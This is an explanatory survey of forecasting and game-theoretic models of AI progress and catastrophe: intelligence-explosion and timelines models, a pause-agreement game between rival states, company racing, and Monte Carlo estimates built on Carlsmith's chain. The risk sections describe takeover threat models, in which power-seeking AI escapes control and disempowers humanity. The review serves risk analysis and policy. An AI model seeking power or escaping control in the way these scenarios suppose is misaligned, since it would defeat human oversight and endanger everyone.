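A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same AI capability with less computing power, or compute. Modellers therefore multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Increasing effective compute produces more capable AI, which can do more AI research tasks, and that research improves the algorithms again. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe this software loop in *Three types of intelligence explosion* as the classic route to an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities.

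The loop speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Many of the models express this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 for innovation in general:

increase in *A* per year = *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, *r*. If *r* is 2, the long-run percentage growth rate of efficiency is twice that of effort.

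If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run, so research effort doubles too. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| β | Return to research *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
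| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 17 months | 48 months | 75 years |

In the first row, each doubling makes the next one about 1.4 times as hard but supplies twice the effort, so progress accelerates. In the last row, each doubling makes the next one 2.8 times as hard, so progress slows. The acceleration in the first row can't continue forever, because it would produce infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. A modeller therefore has to assume some limit to how efficient software can become.

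### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The main inputs are the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all of these tasks and the gap between that and the amount needed for 20 percent. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the program and ran the simulations, and describes how in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

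Davidson's headline estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent, and would be significantly superhuman within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. The three-year figure depends on the gap in effective compute between those two levels. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, a thousandfold gap would take three years to cross and a hundred-thousandfold gap would take five. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, because no AI could yet do all cognitive tasks.

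According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson set the total training requirement by comparison with the human brain. With his original settings, his model predicted AGI in 2040. Updating only the data on compute and algorithms, which both improved faster than he expected, moves the prediction about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the wider economy. In GATE, investment depends on the state of the economy and on what AI can do, so automation can raise output, which pays for more compute and leads to more automation. Adjustment costs limit how fast investment can rise. Epoch calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term also used for climate models that include the economy.

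Users of the GATE website can change the model's parameters and policies, so its main output is a set of scenarios rather than a single forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, the median settings give AGI in 2034. Like Davidson's, GATE's training requirement is based on the brain, so the 2034 date depends on the same uncertain comparison.

### An explosion without new chips

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, ask what software improvements alone could achieve once AI can fully automate AI research. They run a Monte Carlo simulation that varies four main inputs: the initial boost to software progress, the return to research, the distance to the limits of software, and how quickly additional AI researchers working in parallel become less useful.

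Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 percent that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, which include the contribution of new chips, although the simulated gains come only from software.

In the equation above, the return to research largely determines whether progress accelerates, and the limit to software determines how far it can go. The evidence for the limit is especially weak. It consists of people's guesses about how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's, which others then reviewed. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of its authors agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulated range. A wider range would give more weight to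 very dramatic explosions, so the 20 percent could be too low even if everything else in the model were right.

Davidson and Houlden call the model "extremely basic" and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project models the path from today's coding tools to superintelligence in three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results), and finally improves itself after human researchers have become obsolete. The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The inputs include compute, staff numbers and estimates of how fast AI's research taste improves. Monte Carlo runs then produce a distribution of dates.

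The December 2025 version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating AI's time horizon, which is how long a coding task, in human working time, a system can complete at a given success rate. This made the estimate extremely sensitive to whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this one parameter, out of 33, could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

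In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged this weakness and added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate until uplift reaches 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimates current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The table shows the dates that these and other values give, counting from mid-August 2026.

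| Current uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | March 2030 |

The values in the first row come from surveys of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.2 is the upper end of an estimate from a METR study. METR thought this estimate was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. These differences shift the date by years, but by much less than the 21-year range from 2028 to 2049.

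With co-author Brendan Halstead's settings, the full model gives a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered his own forecasts to 60 and 80 percent. All four figures are for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version gave a 26 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43 percent chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design and production. The August version accounts for the time needed to train a new AI before software improvements take effect, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. It also lets the team study policies that reduce the compute available to developers.

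Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident in the forecast because the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods and the rest of the model is the same in each. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but admit that they may have been subconsciously biased and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

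### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines

The AI Futures Project had published an earlier timelines model with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In June, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal (2025), argued that the model had serious flaws. A reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, notes that much of the criticism concerned a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Its author had also found the curve suspicious and had set its probability to about zero when running the code.

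If progress is superexponential, the assumed shape of the curve can matter more than AI's present ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI needs 15 more doublings of its time horizon to reach a given level, and the next one takes five months. If every doubling takes five months, AI reaches that level in 75 months. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, which makes the trend superexponential, AI reaches it in 40 months. Now suppose AI starts with a horizon 64 times shorter, so that it needs 21 doublings. The constant trend takes 30 months longer, but the superexponential one takes only about five months longer.

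The AI Futures Project's defence is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. That is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show whether the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and accepted some of the criticisms. The *AI 2027* team agreed that they could have stated the curve's importance more prominently, but denied trying to hide it. In June 2025 they released a revised model, which titotal thought dealt with some of the objections but not most. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but said that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

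In December 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that the old model had a more basic error, because it left out diminishing returns to software research. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, which amounts to setting β to zero in the research equation. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding.

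In one comparison with median settings, the new model moved the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from the new model's smaller effects from automation. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments. The critics were right that the old forecast was fragile, but much of the correction came from the treatment of automation rather than the disputed curve.

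The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo changed his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Errors in the model do not refute the scenario itself. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also listed wrong predictions, including a Chinese government drive to consolidate the country's AI projects, which did not seem to have happened. This comparison is a useful check on the early part of the scenario, although the project is assessing its own scenario. It can't validate the later part, in which AI research accelerates sharply.

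### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for capabilities to grow ever faster without any growth in staff or chips. They multiply the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

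They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5. The remaining quantity, the gain in research productivity from each additional point on the index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

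The available evidence suggests a smaller increase. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was not clear that AI benefited programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speedup. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speedup would give only 4 percent per point.

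Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. Their numbers favor that conclusion, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculate. Faster growth in effort would push the threshold back up, and there are signs that effort is growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, so the recent value could be higher.

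Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration. Suppose an AI training process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a hundred times more efficient would slightly less than double the efficiency of the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce growth spurts that end when the step AI hasn't improved becomes the constraint. AI might also become very good at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at the broader work that affects the economy.

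Davidson and Houlden assume a fixed stock of chips, which could create another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped most in very large training runs. If better algorithms need ever larger runs to be useful, software progress would stall without new chips. However, researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected more compute, in which case they could look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

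Progress could still be very fast without self-sustaining acceleration. Kwa's model at METR has only eight parameters and makes deliberately cautious assumptions. In it, AI never automates all research tasks, and people must do the rest without AI speeding them up. If AI did 99 percent of the tasks, people could concentrate on the last 1 percent, which would have the same effect as having a hundred times as many researchers. But experiments also need compute. If research output rises with labour to the power of 0.25, a value within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour only about triples output.

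Even so, Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation of AI research is 2032, and in most of his simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate further tasks. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, chose the parameters partly by asking colleagues, and based its structure on the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. He also doubts that anyone can test it on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then. But even without the superexponential curve, the most disputed assumption in the *AI 2027* model, his median date leaves governments less than a decade to prepare.

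## Simulating a pause agreement between rival powers

Two rival states might both prefer a shared pause in AI development to a race, because a pause gives safety research time to catch up. But each may fear that the other will continue development in secret. In Intelligence Rising, at least one capable team usually cheated on such agreements.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a pause agreement could last. It combines a simulation of a leading country and a follower with a closed-form game in which both decide whether to keep the pause. Gan finds that the agreement becomes harder to sustain even while both countries comply. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it would catch up.

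### How a follower catches up

The simulation starts when the leader has an automated coder and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader reaches that point in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader's. This learning, which Gan calls diffusion, closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

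In Gan's model, if the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag, because diffusion slows as there is less left to copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Gan's longer figure is not evidence against theirs, because Gan chose the diffusion rate to match a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

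If both countries race, the simulated probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research meanwhile, and to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. A shared 12-month pause is hardly safer than a unilateral one, but a shared pause can last longer, because the leader can't pause alone for more than a year without losing its lead. A shared pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3 percent.

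These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI defensively. If the follower's AI can still cause a catastrophe after the leader has finished, the risk is 79 percent with a 24-month shared pause and 99 percent with a race.

Some domestic rules backfire when the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from the leader's AI from 75 to 65 percent when the follower is left out of the calculation, but it raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and the less careful follower catches up.

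### When cooperation can hold

In the game, each country either pauses or advances. The payoffs are the same for both.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. With monitoring, inspectors may discover one country's secret advance while the other can still respond. The other country then restarts its own programme, and both receive a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing has a higher payoff than waiting.

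The response window, *w*, is the time the follower would need to overtake the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching the follower within that window, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. This is no better than the payoff from complying, so that chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

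A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to give the same chance. Gan measures intensity as the expected number of discoveries per month if a country is cheating. To deter a secret advance, it must be at least 0.383/*w*, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0). Each country pays 27 times the intensity. It gains 1.5 from a shared pause compared with a race, so it will accept an intensity of at most 1.5/27. Cooperation can hold if

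0.383 / *w* ≤ 1.5 / 27,

which means that the window must be at least 6.89 months. In general terms, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that expect each other to cheat may still race.

Deterrence in this sense offers a government little protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. Lowering that chance to 50 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 1.56, slightly more than it gains from the agreement. A cautious government could therefore refuse an agreement that passes Gan's test.

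### Why time runs out

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two years, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same. The monitoring needed to deter the follower has a cost to each country of 0.86 at the start, 1.20 after a year and 1.80 after two years. This cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than bear it.

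Cooperation could last longer, until month 25.5, if the treaty required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and verified that it did, because keeping the agreement would then be safer and so more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The abstract gives these results one after the other, which makes them look cumulative, but the second involves no extra safety research. Combining the two measures also gives month 31.8, because the game stops applying then. A follower that cheated after that point could not overtake the leader before the planned 36-month pause was due to end.

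The gain from safety research is less certain than the gain from cheaper monitoring. In the simulation, matched research cuts the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, where the assumed risk under cooperation is 10 percent, lowering it by 3.2 percentage points. If the game's risk fell by only the 0.7 points found in the simulation, the research would extend the agreement by about one and a half months instead of six and a half.

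### How far the dates depend on the inputs

Gan calibrated the simulation to judgements rather than data. The 18-month duration, the 75 percent risk from the leader's AI at full speed, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan then fitted the diffusion rate, the follower's research speed and the benefit of safety research to such targets. Gan also assumed the growth of computing power and all the inputs to the game, including the value of controlling advanced AI and the price of monitoring. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the resulting dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

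| Change to the example | Cooperation can hold until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The time to answer a secret advance by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
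| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 19.1 |

The game also uses milder risks than the simulation. When Gan replaced them with the simulated risks of 2.3 percent for a kept pause and 80 percent for a race, cooperation could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so its threat to restart is not credible. If the leader's risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the countries gain less by avoiding a race, and cooperation can hold only until month 0.1.

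The game also applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The game has only two players, whereas Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the pause globally, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

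The finding most likely to hold up with better data is that a fixed inspection standard becomes less adequate each year if the computing power available to a cheat keeps growing. Whatever the true dates are, negotiators could respond with a standard that tightens over time, as Gan suggests.

### How much a country could hide

In Gan's model, cheating is discovered at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries pay for monitoring. Every discovery is true and public, and the model does not include data centres or inspectors. At the minimum monitoring that deters cheating, the average wait for a discovery is about 31 months at the start of the pause and 19 months by month 18. These waits follow from the assumed payoffs, so they don't measure how hard it is to conceal a real project.

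*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, deals with concealment more directly. In this scenario, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its "Plan A", inspectors count chips and audit data centres. A reader's comment below the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that China, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The comment puts the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and a reply adds that this is before accounting for detection. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

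That estimate is an amount of hardware, so it can't be compared directly with Gan's figures, which are in months. The AI Futures Project also assumes that a country cheats by setting chips aside before inspections begin, whereas in Gan's simulation the follower secretly continues its normal programme with computing power that doubles every six months. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow in this way, so the follower's catch-up time would stay the same and the agreement would not become harder to sustain for the reason Gan gives.

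Gan's mechanism better fits another danger, that a country will switch its declared data centres back to research. Plan A lets computing power grow but restricts new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. According to the post, Tom Davidson objects that this creates "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that developers could quickly redirect if the rules broke down. Inspectors on site would probably notice such a switch sooner than Gan's random discoveries imply, but the other country would also have less time to respond.

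Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. They also warn that many small sites could train a model together, and that most of the verification methods they review need years of research before they can be used. The later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could divert is more than 90,000 times that limit. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison shows how much depends on finding existing chips before an agreement starts.

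*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how much risk secret projects pose and how governments could detect them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. A more useful simulation would specify the inspectors' methods and the size of each hidden project, then measure how long each project survived.

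Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but doesn't give a state a reason to keep accepting an agreement as technology and relative power change. Gan's game partly answers this by calculating when one such change would make a state stop supporting the agreement.

### Why companies race

The agreement game treats each country as a single decision-maker. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model of technology to study competition between companies within one country. Each of three companies decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three.

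Gan separates two reasons for racing. One is a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. The other, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the rest falls on its two rivals. The table shows the share of computing power spent on capability research and the resulting probability of catastrophe.

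| | Speed helps win the prize | Speed does not affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each company counts a third of the danger it adds | 50% research, 75% risk | 0.33% research, 12% risk |
| Each company counts all of the danger it adds | 3.1% research, 33% risk | 0.06% research, 6% risk |

A common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff also produces the outcome in the bottom right cell. It lengthens development from 18 months to 69.

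The share of the risk attributed to each cause depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it once companies already count all the danger closes only 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. The two causes reinforce each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much private benefit to justify the same risk. When full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the externality (the danger companies ignore) becomes the larger cause.

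These shares depend on Gan's assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and are not measurements of the AI industry. Gan set the strength of the contest so that this split would be the companies' best choice. The contest therefore accounts for whatever spending the other motives in the model can't explain, including any that really comes from a motive the model omits, such as national pride. At the fitted strength, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Researchers could compare that figure with how often early leaders have kept their position in similar markets.

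The model also can't reproduce the assumed race if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, which should be riskier. But companies that believe these estimates may be racing for reasons the model doesn't capture.

### The White House Accord as a test case

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check that they work, appoint an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

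Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. This follows from the set-up, in which only a change in payoffs or a binding rule can alter a company's pace. The result for safety audits is more informative. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. They would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, at the expense of customer services, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1 percent.

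A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit, but the accord doesn't require companies to spend that much on safety. The model may also understate what audits can do. A board might delay a system after an alarming audit, but Gan's companies can't, since each chooses one research share and keeps it throughout.

A promise by one company achieves less than a rule for all three. If one cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. In the model, publishing every discovery immediately and in full would slow companies as much as the common rule does, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that publication would also help foreign rivals, leaving a country less time to respond to a secret advance.

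Gan is the sole author of both preprints and discloses in each that Anthropic's Claude, under Gan's direction, derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the text, and that Gan checked all the output. Readers can verify the arithmetic of the agreement game by hand, but other researchers would need to rerun the code or rebuild the model to confirm the simulated risks and catch-up times.

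## Monte Carlo estimates of catastrophe

Gan's simulations of a pause take the risk of full-speed AI development as an input. Other researchers try to calculate such a risk by splitting the catastrophe into steps. For an AI to take control from humanity, for example, someone must build a dangerous system, the system must escape control, and everyone who tries to stop it must fail. The researchers estimate the probability of each step if all the earlier steps have happened, then multiply these conditional probabilities. If each of the three is 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 12.5 percent.

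A single guess doesn't show how unsure the analyst is. Monte Carlo simulation, which Davidson and Houlden used for their growth model, replaces each guess with random draws. Suppose each of the three steps has a probability that is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. A program draws the three probabilities independently and multiplies them. The last column of the table shows how many catastrophes to expect in 800 cases.

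| Steps drawn at 90% | Share of draws | Probability of catastrophe | Catastrophes in 800 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 72.9% | 72.9 |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% | 24.3 |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% | 2.7 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The mean probability of catastrophe is still 12.5 percent, yet half the draws give a probability below 1 percent, because low and high values do not cancel out in a product. A step with a 10 percent probability cuts the product to a tenth, and later steps cannot raise it because no probability exceeds one. Most of the mean comes from the one-eighth of draws in which every step is likely.

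A government that must decide now whether to pay for a precaution needs the mean risk. If it relied on the typical draw, it would ignore the cases that produce nearly three quarters of the catastrophes. The spread also matters if the government can learn more before acting, because it might want very different policies for a risk of 0.1 percent and a risk of 73 percent.

### Carlsmith's chain as a simulation input

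In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises: (1) by 2070, it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) building them safely is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of them seek power in harmful ways; (5) they end up disempowering almost all of humanity; and (6) this is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He multiplied his probabilities for the six premises and got about 5 percent, which he later raised to about 10 percent.

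*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) turned this chain into a simulation. Bates, a health economist who posted the essay online as Froolow, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if AGI is invented. Because the contest assumed AGI, he dropped Carlsmith's first premise. He also added a step to exclude cases in which people order an AI to wipe out humanity, since the contest asked about AI that escapes control.

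The inputs came from an online survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to argue that the apparent absence of alien civilisations is not surprising.

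Bates's main estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6 percent, but he considered the distribution more important. The risk was below 3 percent in just over half of the simulated chains and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that funders should try to find out whether we do.

### Objections to the 1.6 percent

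The headline figure of 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting the result back to a probability. For probabilities of 1 and 50 percent, this gives about 9 percent, whereas the simple mean is 25.5 percent. Some evidence suggests that the geometric mean works well for combining several people's forecasts of one event. Critics replied that it is the wrong average for a set of possible worlds, and Bates's own distribution supports their objection. If 5 percent of the possibilities carry a risk of at least 50 percent, they add at least 2.5 percentage points to the simple mean, which is already more than the headline figure.

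Other readers objected that the steps are correlated. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align may also think it will be easy to contain. In the three-step example, suppose one person answers 10 percent at every step and another answers 90 percent. Their overall estimates are 0.1 and 72.9 percent, with a mean of 36.5 percent. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 12.5 percent, because most of the resulting combinations match neither person's views.

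Bates replied that the correlations in his survey were modest and mostly involved a single step. He also calculated the result with each respondent's answers kept together, so the two objections can be considered separately.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the simple mean. Using the geometric mean instead of the simple mean has a much larger effect, cutting the estimate to between a sixth and an eighth of its value. With the simple mean and unmixed answers, the survey gives a figure close to the Future Fund's 15 percent. Bates thought an error of about half was tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten. He said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that no single number could replace the distribution.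 That is a reasonable defence of the essay's argument, but it means giving up the headline figure.

The simulation wasn't needed for the simple mean either. One reader pointed out that when a program draws the steps independently, the mean of the products approaches the product of the mean answers. Bates multiplied the mean answers and got 9.74 percent, almost exactly the simulated value.

A few very low answers also lowered the estimate considerably. When Bates followed another reader's suggestion and removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent. He agreed that this was an important limitation he had overlooked. He also acknowledged that almost all of his respondents put the overall risk above 1.6 percent, so the figure is a poor summary of what they believed.

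It is also unclear what the distribution describes. Bates compared the uncertainty to that of owning a house that may have been wired by a bad electrician. The yearly risk of fire is either 1 or 50 percent, and the owner should find out which before buying expensive insurance. But the survey asked for single numbers. One respondent might answer 50 percent because they think the outcome depends on later decisions, and another because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. The spread in the simulation measures disagreement between respondents, which may be weak evidence of how many such worlds are possible.

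Jonas, Echo and colleagues object in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* that a figure such as 1.6 percent gives no guidance unless one knows which conditions would have to combine. That is a fair criticism of the number alone, but less fair of Bates's analysis, which sets out a chain of conditions.

The chain of steps may itself be wrong, because it contains only one route to catastrophe and critics thought there were several. If two independent routes each had a 12.5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the total would be 23.4 percent. Bates answered that critics who believe in several routes should publish a model of them. He added that merging some of his steps barely changed the headline figure, but the merged model still has only one route. He conceded that his model also assumes only one AGI is ever built, whereas in reality containing one system would not guarantee containing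 the next.

### Mapping the causes first

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which began publishing in 2021, extended a 2019 map by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. In its diagrams, each node is a disputed claim, such as whether AI progress will be sudden, and arrows show which other claims depend on it. The aim was to agree on this structure before asking experts for probabilities.

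Such a map can represent both features that Bates's chain lacks. Several arrows can lead to catastrophe, so a program can combine the routes instead of treating each one as a further obstacle. One node can also influence many others. If the difficulty of alignment affects all three steps in the earlier example, the program draws a value for it once in each run and uses that value to set the probability of every step. This produces the correlated result of 36.5 percent without a separate correction.

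The drawback is that a large map needs many judgements. A node with four yes-or-no causes has 16 possible combinations, and each may need its own probability. When Bates wrote his essay, he was still waiting for the project's numbers and expected them to replace his own.

### SaferAI's models of cyber harm

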